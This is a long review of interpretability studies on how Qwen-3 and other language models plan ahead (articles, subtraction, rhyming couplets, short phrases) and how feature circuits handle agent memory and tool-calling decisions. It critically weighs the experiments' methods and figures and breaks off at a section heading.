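The small models that Lehmann and colleagues tested often had the right numbers for two entities but did not use them to compare the two. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in a much simpler choice, between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose the article before it outputs the noun that determines it. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether Qwen-3 models choose the article by planning the noun, and at what size.

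### What counts as planning

They call this latent planning, because the plan exists only in the model's internal activity and not in its written output. A model plans in this sense if it has a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output words that lead up to it, such as "an" before "accountant".

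Earlier studies often only decoded a future word with a probe. This satisfies neither condition, because the model may not use the information the probe decodes.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such experiment and checked whether the model used the information the probe found. Models read the first sentence of a children's story and wrote a second sentence that introduced an animal. Before a model began to write, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals it would choose. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer of Llama-3 8B and close to 0.6 in Qwen-3 8B.

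The researchers then replaced the activity at that token, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, so what the probe detected had little influence on the choice of animal, at least at that position. The sentences also didn't prepare for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

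### From "accountant" to "an"

The main test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The expected noun takes "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105, so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the share of the 105 cases in which the model outputs "an".

They traced a feature circuit for every example and labelled some of the circuits by hand. In the 14B model, the accountant example works like this:

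1. At "is", the last word of the prompt, features for accounting become active.
2. These activate features that promote "accountant" or its first token, "acc".
3. The "accountant" features activate other features that promote "an".
4. The model outputs "an", followed by "accountant".

The accounting features don't seem to be specialised for planning. They simply represent the word, and also respond to it in ordinary text.

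A second task requires subtraction as well as grammar. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should output "is" and then "1", while any larger answer needs "are". Here "are" is the common form and "is" the rare one. All five models did well on the common form in both tasks, but differed on the rare one:

| Model | Recall for "an" | Recall for "is" | Active planning features when the right article is "an" |
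|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0% | Fails | Few |
| 1.7B | 0% | Fails | Few |
| 4B | Intermediate | Just below chance | Many when the model succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
| 8B | Intermediate, higher than 4B | 100% | Many when the model succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
| 14B | Above 80% | 100% | Many in both cases |

With a pass mark of 80%, the behavioural threshold lies between 8B and 14B parameters for "an", but between 4B and 8B for "is". Neither range is a general threshold for planning, because the results differ even though the models are the same and both tasks require looking one word past the next.

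The small models fail despite being able to do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. The smaller ones did so even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models did much worse after the wrong verb because they tended to change the number to fit it. Given "is", they often output "1" even when several dogs remained.

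Instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests, also affects these scores. The models in the table had received it. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, which had not. From 1.7B upwards, the base models had somewhat higher recall for "an", but none reached high recall for "is", even at 14B. Whether a model of a given size reaches high recall can therefore depend on its later training.

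### Planning features at 4B and 8B

To test planning features on the whole dataset, the researchers used a rule to find them automatically. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at the last word of the prompt and either promotes the planned noun directly or has that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. The features found this way resembled those the researchers had picked by hand.

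The researchers ablated the planning features on examples that a model got right and amplified them fivefold on examples that it got wrong. Where "an" was the right article, ablation lowered its probability and amplification raised it greatly. Both interventions worked in the 4B, 8B and 14B models, but neither had much effect when the right article was "a". As a control, the researchers also ablated and amplified random active features. Ablating these occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them didn't help.

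Planning features like the accountant feature work largely through later features, such as those for saying "an", rather than by pushing the output directly towards an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating both interventions while holding all the other features at their original values, so that only a direct effect could reach the output. Ablation then did less damage, and amplification lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it.

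Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case "an" would just be the start of that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar features and effects. The reply is reasonable, but both tasks involve about the shortest plan possible, for the word immediately after the next one.

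The last column of the table suggests why the mid-sized models are unreliable. When the 4B and 8B models wrongly output "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly output "an". Amplifying the active features helped, so the connection from the noun to the article must already exist. These models seem to fail because they don't activate the noun strongly enough before choosing the article. The 14B model's occasional failures need another explanation, because it had nearly as many active planning features when it failed as when it succeeded.

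By these tests, the circuit threshold for "an" is 1.7B–4B, well below the behavioural threshold of 8B–14B. The evidence about the two smallest models is weaker. They never output "an", so there were no successes to test with ablation, and multiplying an inactive feature's activation by five still gives zero. They seldom had active planning features, but they could have the later part of the circuit, from noun to article, without using it.

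Part of a circuit can therefore exist and influence the output in models that still fail much of the time. Detecting a circuit at 4B is no evidence that the model meets a reliability target, and the model's failures don't show that the mechanism is missing. A better prompt or some fine-tuning might activate the mechanism more often, but Hanna and Ameisen tested neither, and a user can't apply a fivefold amplification through a prompt.

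### When neither form is the default

All the clear effects come from the rarer form. That makes sense if a model uses "a" and "are" by default and needs a plan only to override the default, but then the result may not extend to choices that have no default.

Spanish offers a fairer test because its two articles are more evenly split. In 411 descriptions, 223 nouns took "el" and 188 took "la". Qwen-3's recall for "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%, and ablating or amplifying planning features had little effect. The main problem was that few such features were active, and the active ones often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is weak in Spanish. That may be right, but the main finding still lacks support from a balanced task of the same kind.

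An experiment in Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well, was more successful. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. The researchers suppressed the planning features for one sentence and inserted those from another, such as replacing bird features with painting features. The model switched to the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases at the smallest size and 52% at best, and the rate generally rose with size. When the researchers blocked indirect effects, the rate was roughly half as high. The experiment used only ten sentences, but many measure words were possible, so the model could not simply default to one of two options.

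### Rhyming couplets

Choosing an article requires planning only one word ahead, while writing a rhyming couplet could involve planning a whole line. The idea of testing couplets comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a proprietary Anthropic model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The whole phrase leading up to the rhyme changed, as expected if the model was planning backward from the rhyme.

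Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3. They had the 32B model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, asked each model for a second line, and checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When words with only matching vowels also counted, such as "craze" and "page", the 14B model succeeded about 80% of the time and the 8B model more than 70%. Smaller models failed more often. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 0.6B model's line ended in "sing".

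In the larger models, a rhyming circuit operates mostly late in the second line, where features that detect the approaching end of a line become active. These features cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound to match, such as "-ayed". The heads carry that information forward, and the model picks a word that fits.

Feature circuits freeze attention patterns, so the researchers had to test separately how the models look back to the end of the first line. When they amplified the near-end features early in the second line, models larger than 0.6B produced a rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. When they suppressed these features, models that had rhymed on every selected example rhymed less than 20% of the time. Redirecting the attention of five heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming considerably. These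 results are good evidence for the circuit, but it retrieves the rhyme when it is needed, which requires little planning.

To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted strongly amplified ones from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. The researchers count this as forward planning, but it is a modest form. The model has just read the word it must rhyme with and would represent its sound anyway, so changing those features is rather like changing the word itself.

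Backward planning would mean that the model also words the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model fill it in. If the lines written with steering suited the new rhyme better, the model should have produced it more often after them. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, even though steering had changed the wording in the 8B and 14B models by more than random sampling would. Steering stayed on while the model completed both kinds of line, which may have hidden a small difference. Results for the two largest models leaned slightly towards backward planning.

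### Planning within a phrase

Some couplet circuits in the 14B model were different. In a line that ended "in the night", a feature for saying "night" was active before the model wrote the words leading up to it. This could be a plan for the phrase, though not for the whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen tested such features outside poetry by amplifying them to steer models towards a target word as they continued fragments of children's stories. They counted a continuation as planned if it contained the target word, made sense up to that word, and had earlier wording that changed to suit the word. For example, in one continuation a girl saw a cat and followed it. With steering towards "night", she saw a cat "in the night" instead. Steering towards "dream" produced "had a recurring dream".

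Larger models produced the target word more often, and when they did, they adapted the wording more often. But even the 14B model met all three conditions in only 10% of cases. The trend with size is hard to interpret because the researchers steered each model towards a different set of ten words, the ones with the most features of this kind in that model. They also judged by hand whether the model had adapted the wording, and the results depended on how strongly they steered. The examples suggest that these models can plan within a phrase, but not that they do so often.

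### The same question in other model families

The main study covers only Qwen-3, because suitable transcoders were available for all five sizes. Mao and colleagues used the same transcoders to study agent memory. Three other studies suggest that the main study's thresholds depend on the model family and the task.

The most direct challenge comes from Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), who tested 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1B to 32B parameters in *What's the plan?*. In one experiment, they steered models at the end of a question from one answer, such as "elephant", towards another, such as "whale". All the models then used "a" more often and "an" less often. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal from 1B parameters upwards, though weaker in small models.

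This conflicts with the Qwen-3 results less than it seems to. Steering supplies the plan from outside, so it tests whether a planned noun can influence the article. It doesn't test whether the model activates the noun strongly enough on its own, which is where Qwen-3 4B and 8B appear to fail. Maar and colleagues also selected questions that at least two of three small models could answer. Their steering vectors average all the activity at one position, so they may carry information about the article as well as the noun. The study is still a good reason not to assume that the circuit first appears at 1.7B–4B in language models generally.

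The two studies also disagree about couplets. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", it might still produce "trick". In all 23 models, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance, which they take as evidence of backward planning. But a model could pass this test by choosing "trick" just before writing "every", without having planned the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of this kind of planning within a phrase.

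Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, provide the clearest comparison between model families. At the last word of the first line, they replaced the model's activity in every layer with activity from a line that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

| Approximate size | Qwen-3 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1B | 1% (0.6B) | – | – |
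| 1B–2B | 15% (1.7B) | 37% (1B) | 59% (1B) |
| 3B–4B | 42% (4B) | 78% (4B) | 87% (3B) |
| 8B–14B | 53% (8B), 63% (14B) | 90% (12B) | 79% (8B) |
| 27B and above | 76% (32B) | 85% (27B) | 75% (70B) |

Llama-3 1B did about as well as Qwen-3 14B, with less than a tenth of the parameters. Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines, and a model can score high just by looking up the rhyme word and matching it. Even so, someone who studied only Qwen-3 would greatly overestimate the size this behaviour requires.

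Ma and Rui also ran a stricter test of planning by replacing the activity at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented "rabbit". A probe could predict the coming rhyme from this activity in many models, and more accurately in the largest ones. But replacing the activity changed the rhyme in 67% of cases in Gemma-3 27B and at most 7% in every other model. In Gemma-3 27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. Llama-3 70B is more than twice as large but showed no such effect, so greater size isn't sufficient, at least for this mechanism. The probe results alone would have suggested planning in models that don't rely on it.

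Whether a single model plans can also depend on the task. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no sign of planning, since features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last step. On some programming tasks, though, the same model met their criteria for planning. When sorting a list by the second item in each entry, it wrote a comma partly because it was going to specify item "1" a few tokens later. Suppressing the feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed. On other programming tasks, the model chose each token without a detectable plan.

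### Why planning might come late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the future word and learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs by task, so the circuit for articles doesn't help with couplets. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has run out of simpler ways to reduce its loss, starting with the most common cases in its training text. This resembles Gu and colleagues' explanation of why small models don't store rare facts.

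Ordinary pretraining also penalizes a failure to plan only slightly. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own earlier output. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it incurs a small loss on that token, but it then reads the correct "an" and can still predict "accountant". When the model generates text itself, it has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen think that reinforcement learning on a model's own output, where earlier mistakes affect the final reward, may do more to encourage planning.

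The researchers did not test this explanation by training models in different ways, and the comparison with base models supports it only weakly. Only the instruction-tuned versions had high recall for "is", but the researchers attribute this to the mathematics in that training, and the base models were slightly better at choosing "an".

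## Agent memory in Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models

Mao and colleagues found that Qwen-3 0.6B often stores the right facts in an agent's memory, but they detected no circuit for extracting them. This is nearly the reverse of Qwen-3 4B, which had features for planning a noun but often chose the wrong article. The only memory circuit they detected at 0.6B was the one for deciding what to do with a fact. They conclude that small models can manage memories before they can reliably extract facts or answer from them. That would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a small model for an agent, but the conclusion depends heavily on what the method can detect.

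### Three calls to one model

A language model retains nothing from earlier conversations, so an agent has to store what it may need and put it back into the prompt later. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) divides this work into writing, managing and reading memories. In the agents that Mao and colleagues studied, each is a separate call to the same language model:

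- Write extracts facts about the user from a conversation.
- Manage compares a new fact with a stored one and chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.
- Read answers a question using facts from the store.

Ordinary software searches the store between these calls, without using the language model. It turns each text into a list of numbers and picks the five stored facts whose numbers best match those of the new fact or the question.

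Write can fail silently, as Manage did with the car fact. If Write misses a fact, the store lacks it, and Read then produces a fluent answer from whatever is stored, perhaps many conversations later. By then, a wrong answer looks the same whichever call caused it.

### How the circuits were traced

The main experiments used mem0, an open-source memory framework that stores facts as plain sentences. Mao and colleagues took their material from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions, each with one to four relevant conversations mixed in with many irrelevant ones. They traced 200 feature circuits for each operation in each model, using four sizes of Qwen-3 and two of Google's Gemma-3. They traced only cases that the model got right, as judged by a 32B Qwen-3 model.

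The traced prompts were 45 to 65 tokens long and stopped partway through a structured output so that the next token would be informative. That token is the command for Manage and the start of the answer for Read. For Write, it is the word after "User", which is usually a verb. So when the user says "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii", the test measures how the model begins the fact, not whether it goes on to mention Hawaii.

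The table shows the causal gaps, which measure how much more the output changes when researchers ablate ten circuit features than when they ablate ten random features.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
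| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In Qwen-3, only the gaps for Write and Read at 0.6B have confidence intervals that include zero. The circuit threshold for both operations therefore lies between 0.6B and 4B. Manage has a detectable circuit even in the smallest model, so its threshold has no lower limit. Mao and colleagues call this pattern "control before content", and Gemma-3 follows it too.

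In the 8B model's Manage circuit, features in layers 13 to 18 respond to what the user said, whatever the eventual command. Features in layers 19 to 28 favour particular commands, though the features for UPDATE and DELETE overlap by more than half. In the same model's Write circuit for the Hawaii sentence, features in layer 22 identify the subject, those in layer 28 respond to particular words, and those in layer 34 group the words into broader categories.

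### The hub that Write and Read share

Layer 34 also matters for Read. In the 8B model, about ten features near this layer recur in both Read and Write, and Mao and colleagues call this cluster a hub. It appeared in 45 of the 60 Write graphs they had set aside for testing. They found similar hubs in the last few layers of the 4B and 14B models, but none in the 0.6B model. They suggest that the hub appears together with the ability to handle content.

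The number of shared features gives only partial support to this idea. The paper reports overlap as the number of features common to both operations divided by the number that belong to at least one. Converted back to counts, the overlaps among each operation's 30 most recurrent features are:

| Model | Shared by Write and Read | Shared by Write and Manage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 8 | 4 |
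| Qwen-3 8B | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 5 | 0 |

In Qwen-3, Write and Read share almost as many features at 0.6B, where there is supposedly no hub, as at 4B. The features differ mainly in their location. At 0.6B, Write's top features are scattered over the last ten layers, while at 4B, 25 of the 30 are in the last four. But Manage's features are also concentrated in the final layers at 4B, with 15 in the last two layers compared with Write's 14. The increase in sharing is clearer in Gemma-3, where the number of features shared by Write and Read rises from 6 at 1B to 13 at 4B.

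Mao and colleagues describe the hub as recruited rather than created. This is partly true by definition, because neither memory framework they studied trains the model, and a prompt can't create new circuits. Their more interesting claim is that the hub helps the model use any facts in its prompt, and works in a distinctive way when those facts are presented as memories.

### Transplanting and steering the hub

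To find out what the hub contains, Mao and colleagues saved its activity on one prompt and inserted it into an unrelated one. In the 8B model, inserting activity from one Read prompt into another changed the top answer in 110 of 200 cases. Inserting Read activity into Write prompts changed it in 185 cases, and inserting Write activity into Read prompts changed it in 20. The model never switched to the answer from the other prompt, so they conclude that the hub holds information about the current context, not the answer itself.

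Unrelated activity might also just disrupt the model, especially when it is moved from a prompt that calls for a noun into one that calls for a verb. The control doesn't rule this out. The researchers transplanted other features from the same layers, chosen by shifting the index numbers of the hub features, and saw no change. But nearly all features are inactive on any given prompt, so most of these transplants probably replaced zero with zero.

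At 4B, transplants between Read prompts changed none of the 200 answers, but ablating ten Read features lowered the top answer's probability by an average of 0.368. The hub features may have nearly the same values on every prompt. Swapping them would then do nothing, while setting them to zero would remove a constant that the rest of the model depends on. The same problem can affect experiments that zero attention heads. It may also inflate the Write gap of 0.697 at 4B, because three of the hub's features were active in every Write graph. Replacing the features with their average values would show how much of the gap comes from information about the conversation.

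The steering experiment used 200 general-knowledge questions that the model could already answer. Each came in three versions: with a memory that supported the right answer, with one that contradicted it, and with no memory. The researchers averaged the hub's activity in the first two versions and subtracted its activity in the third:

memory direction = ½ (supporting memory + conflicting memory) − no memory

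They then added or subtracted this direction on the prompts with a conflicting memory, and measured the log-probability of the memory's answer minus that of the answer the model already knew. An increase in this difference means the model relies more on the memory.

| Model | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| Qwen-3 8B | −0.53 | +0.10 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.43 | +0.30 |

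At 14B the direction works as intended, but its effect is modest. The +0.30 shift multiplies the odds of the model giving the memory's answer over the one it already knows by about 1.35. At 4B, pushing either way along the direction makes the model rely less on the memory, which looks more like damage to the model than control over how it uses the memory.

To test whether the direction is specific to memory, Mao and colleagues gave the 8B model the same facts without the heading and instructions that mark them as memories. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the memory direction, where 1 means identical. Two directions from random halves of the memory prompts had a similarity of 0.94. The framing therefore changes the hub's activity, although any change of wording might have a similar effect.

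The evidence that the framing changes the direction's effect is much weaker. Adding the memory direction to memory prompts changed the measure by −2.30, making the memory's answer about ten times less likely relative to the known one. But the table lists +0.10 for what should be the same intervention on the same model, and the claim of a memory-specific direction depends on the −2.30 result.

### Larger models and smaller gaps

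In Qwen-3, all three gaps are largest at 4B. Mao and colleagues suspected that larger models spread the work over more features, so that removing ten does less damage. They tested this for Write by ablating different numbers of features:

| Features ablated | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.697 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| 20 | 0.729 | 0.260 | 0.383 |
| 50 | 0.702 | 0.297 | 0.426 |
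| 100 | 0.721 | 0.358 | 0.410 |

The 4B gap hardly changes after the first ten features are ablated, while the other two gaps keep growing for longer, so some spreading occurs. But even with 100 features ablated, the 8B gap is only half as large as the 4B gap. Spreading over more features of this kind therefore explains only part of the decline, and compensation by other pathways may explain the rest.

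For Manage, the gap falls from 0.417 at 4B to 0.048 at 14B, which does not mean that the 14B model has almost lost the ability to choose a memory command. The paper counts 0.048 as a detected circuit because its confidence interval runs from 0.021 to 0.075, but in Gemma-3 1B it treats larger gaps of 0.06 and 0.05 as showing that Write and Read have no circuit. The order of the operations in Gemma-3 is clear enough, but these results do not establish that the 1B model lacks content circuits.

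### What the 0.6B model can do without a detected circuit

The small model's behaviour is another reason to doubt that it lacks machinery for handling content. Mao and colleagues ran the full memory system on LongMemEval and measured how often it stored the right fact and how often its final answer was correct.

| Model | Right fact stored | Question answered correctly | Second figure divided by first |
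|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 54.0% | 34.0% | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 83.8% | 56.2% | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 90.0% | 57.4% | 0.64 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 92.2% | 58.6% | 0.64 |

Write performance clearly improves with model size, and with a pass mark of 80%, its behavioural threshold would fall between 0.6B and 4B, the same interval as the circuit threshold. But a model that stores the right fact more than half the time must have some way of extracting it.

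The last column makes the claim about Read look even weaker. If right answers generally depend on stored facts, the 0.6B model turns those facts into answers about as often as the 14B model does. The ratio is a rough guide, because some questions need several facts and a model may guess the answers to others. Still, it doesn't suggest that Read changes much between 0.6B and 4B. Most of the small model's disadvantage seems to come from facts it never stored.

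The method could miss a working mechanism because it follows information through the MLP layers and holds attention fixed, while extracting a fact or answering from a short memory is largely a matter of copying words from the prompt. Attention heads do this copying even in models far smaller than 0.6B. The 0.6B model got all 400 of the traced Write and Read prompts right, so something in it produced those outputs.

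The choice of features may also favour Manage, because the ablation removes the ten that recur most often across prompts. A choice among four commands can use the same features every time, but the right word for a fact or an answer differs from prompt to prompt. Even at 8B, the ten most general features in the Write circuit account for only 6.6% of the total influence, while 58 features for particular words account for 27.4%. If the 0.6B model relied mainly on features for particular words, removing the ten most common features could easily leave its answers intact.

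Some evidence points to a real internal difference. At 0.6B, the most recurrent Read features respond only to formatting, such as punctuation. At 8B, features at the positions of the stored facts account for 62% of the influence on the answer. Differences between transcoders are unlikely to explain the missing signal. The 0.6B and 14B models used transcoders with fewer active features than the other two models, but the 14B model still had a Write gap of 0.351.

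The use of MLP features for content probably changes somewhere between 0.6B and 4B. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders also cover the 1.7B model, so researchers could use them to narrow this range.

The causal gap for Manage doesn't show that the model compares the two facts sensibly. A model that favoured UPDATE regardless of the facts would also have features that raise the probability of UPDATE on many prompts, and ablating them would produce a gap. Restricting the study to correct cases doesn't rule this out, because UPDATE is often the correct command, as it was in 48% of the traced cases at 8B. The 0.6B model's mistake with the car fact shows that a model can have a detectable Manage circuit and still destroy a memory for no reason.

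### A second memory framework

Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with A-MEM, a framework that stores memories as linked notes. Its Write call produces keywords, a short context and tags instead of a sentence. Its Manage call determines whether a new note should change existing ones, and may rewrite their context and tags.

At 8B, Read shares 13 of its top 30 features between A-MEM and mem0, and Write shares five, including the hub's most frequent feature. Each layer has 163,840 possible features, so chance would produce far less overlap. This is good evidence that the hub doesn't depend on mem0's exact prompts.

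The size threshold is less consistent across frameworks. In the current version of the paper, Manage is again causal at 0.6B under A-MEM, but so is Write. The same small model therefore has a detectable circuit for extracting keywords but no detectable circuit for starting a sentence about the user. The output format evidently affects what the method finds, so a threshold for Write has to be specific to the framework as well as the model family.

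An earlier version of the paper, which covered only Qwen-3, reported that neither Write nor Read had a detectable signal at 0.6B under either framework. It also drew a stronger lesson for deployment, that small models appear competent at managing memories while silently failing to extract and use facts, and it advised developers to test extraction separately before choosing a model. The advice is sound, but the 54% storage rate supports it better than the missing circuit does. A causal gap also can't justify the claim that small models appear competent at managing memories.

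### Amplifying the circuits

If a circuit helps a model store facts, strengthening it might make the agent more reliable. Mao and colleagues amplified a broad set of Write and Read features while the full memory system ran, and also switched the same features off. The table shows how often the right fact entered the store.

| Change to the features | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 53.6% | 79.4% | 24.0% | 96.8% |
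| No change | 54.0% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Doubled | 53.2% | 83.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Multiplied by 5 | 21.8% | 21.8% | 93.2% | 79.4% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 54.6% | 86.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% |

Only the 8B model stored more facts at every strength of amplification. The best setting raised the model's share of correct answers from 57.4% to 59.8%, or 12 more questions out of 500. Tenfold amplification lowered that share below 57.4%. Mao and colleagues reasonably conclude that amplification is too fragile to use as a repair.

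The top row is harder to reconcile with the causal gaps. Switching the features off lowers storage by 66 percentage points in the 8B model but by less than five in the 4B model, even though the Write gap at 4B is three times as large. At 14B, switching them off improves storage about as much as amplifying them tenfold. The two experiments use different sets of features, but the comparison shows how poorly an effect on one token can predict an effect on the whole system.

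Amplifying the features fivefold also gives odd results. Storage falls to exactly 21.8% at both 0.6B and 4B, then returns to slightly above normal with tenfold amplification. The earlier version of the paper suggests a resonance at fivefold strength in the 4B model, but an error in the two runs would explain the pattern at least as well. If the drop at 0.6B is real, it is evidence that the features found there are relevant, because amplifying random features changed the results by less than one point at every size.

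### Finding the call that failed

The study's practical product is a method for tracing a wrong answer back to Write, Manage or Read. For each operation, the researchers chose 30 features that set it apart from the others. They then took cases in which the 8B model's final answer had little overlap with the right one, and for each case:

1. recorded the model's top output and its probability;
2. ablated the Write features, the Manage features and the Read features in turn;
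3. blamed the operation whose ablation lowered the probability most.

This method doesn't obviously work. The features come from successful cases, so one might expect a failed operation to depend on them less, not more. The method therefore has to be judged by its accuracy.

The circuit method identified the labelled operation in 147 of 193 failures, or 76.2%. A language model that read the record of each case without special training scored 73.1%, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 67.4%. The circuit method's lead over the language model was six cases, and the margin of error on its 76.2% is about six percentage points in either direction, so this is little evidence that it is better than asking another model.

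The labels contain errors too. Mao and colleagues labelled a failure as Write if the right fact never entered the store, and as Read if the fact was there but the answer was wrong. A language model assigned the Manage labels and agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time. There were 76 Write failures, but a 90% storage rate over 500 questions would leave only 50 without the right fact. Both figures can be right if the storage rate counts individual facts and some questions need several.

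The reported score of 51.0% for one simple baseline, always guessing the most common label, doesn't match the data. That label, Read, covers 79 of the 193 cases, or 40.9%. Excluding the 38 Manage failures leaves 155 cases, and 79 out of 155 is 51.0%. The researchers may have calculated the baseline on this smaller set, in which case it isn't comparable with the 76.2%.

The method is also least accurate at 4B, the smallest size with reported results, where its average accuracy is 57.1%, compared with 70.4% at 14B. Mao and colleagues attribute this to a less mature circuit, but the causal gaps are largest at 4B. For small models, analyzing the logs with a separate language model probably works better, and it requires no transcoders.

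When the correct facts are known, a developer can test each memory operation directly instead of relying on this kind of diagnosis. *HaluMem* (2025) introduces a benchmark that scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. Developers can use such tests to find which operation is too weak before deploying the agent, but not to classify new failures in everyday use, where nobody has listed the correct facts in advance.

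### Failures outside the three calls

The three labels leave out the search of the store. If the right fact is in the store but the search doesn't find it, the labelling rule counts this as a Read failure, even though the model never saw the fact. This may be common. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* tests three ways of storing conversations and three ways of searching them on a benchmark of questions about long conversations, and most failures arose in the search. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods, but varied by only 3 to 8 points across storage methods.

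In the same comparison, storing raw pieces of the conversation without calling a language model worked as well as extracting facts, or better. This is encouraging for small models because it removes the operation in which Qwen-3 0.6B lost nearly half of the right facts. However, the model then has to find the answer in longer, messier text during Read.

Developers can remove Manage as well. Mao and colleagues studied an older version of mem0, and the company behind it has since dropped the choice between commands. It explains in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that updates sometimes erased important details and deletions removed facts that mattered later. The new version only adds facts, so if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store.

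Mem0 reports that after the redesign, its overall LongMemEval score rose from 67.8% to 94.4%, and its score on questions about facts that had changed rose from 79.5% to 93.6%. The redesign also improved search and added storage of what the agent had said, so the gain doesn't all come from removing Manage. Without Manage, an agent can't overwrite the car fact with the hiking preference, whatever the size of its model.

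Because the new version adds facts without deleting any, a small model no longer has to decide which to keep, but when it answers, it may have to work out which of two stored facts is still true. The store also keeps growing, as Mem0 warns in its documentation, and the search has to rank current facts above outdated ones. On a benchmark with a million tokens of history, the new version scored only 35.7% on resolving contradictions, its lowest result in any category.

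## Choosing and calling tools

Mem0's Manage step always had to pick one of four memory commands, but an agent with tools, such as a web search or an email program, decides both whether to call a tool and which one to call. It may answer from memory when it should have searched, or run a search when the user wanted an email sent. Researchers have found internal directions that influence each decision, but the evidence for a size threshold is poor in both cases.

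### Whether to call a tool

Many models open every tool call with a special marker, so a reply that starts with this marker shows that the model has chosen to call a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used this to study the decision in Qwen-3 8B with its written reasoning turned off. They gave the model a file-writing tool and pairs of prompts that differed in one verb. When asked to "write" a function, the model called the tool, and when asked to "discuss" the same function, it replied in text. They used five verbs of each kind and kept 500 pairs that showed this contrast.

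Activation patching located the decision. The researchers took the activity entering layer 24 at the last token of a "write" prompt and inserted it into the matching "discuss" prompt. The model then called the tool every time. Next, they averaged the difference over 300 of the pairs:

tool-call vector = mean of (activity on the "write" prompt − activity on the "discuss" prompt)

On the other 200 pairs, adding this vector to the "discuss" prompts always produced a call, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts always prevented one. After rescaling, the same direction also controlled calls to tools for web search, database queries and email.

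These perfect scores come from short prompts in which one verb decided the outcome. Gong and colleagues also tried the unchanged vector on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations, using prompts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens that offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The direction therefore affects tool calling in realistic agent prompts, but the model still made most of its calls after the vector was subtracted. The test checked only the first token of each reply, so it did not measure whether the calls were useful.

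### The tendency that the prompt sets up

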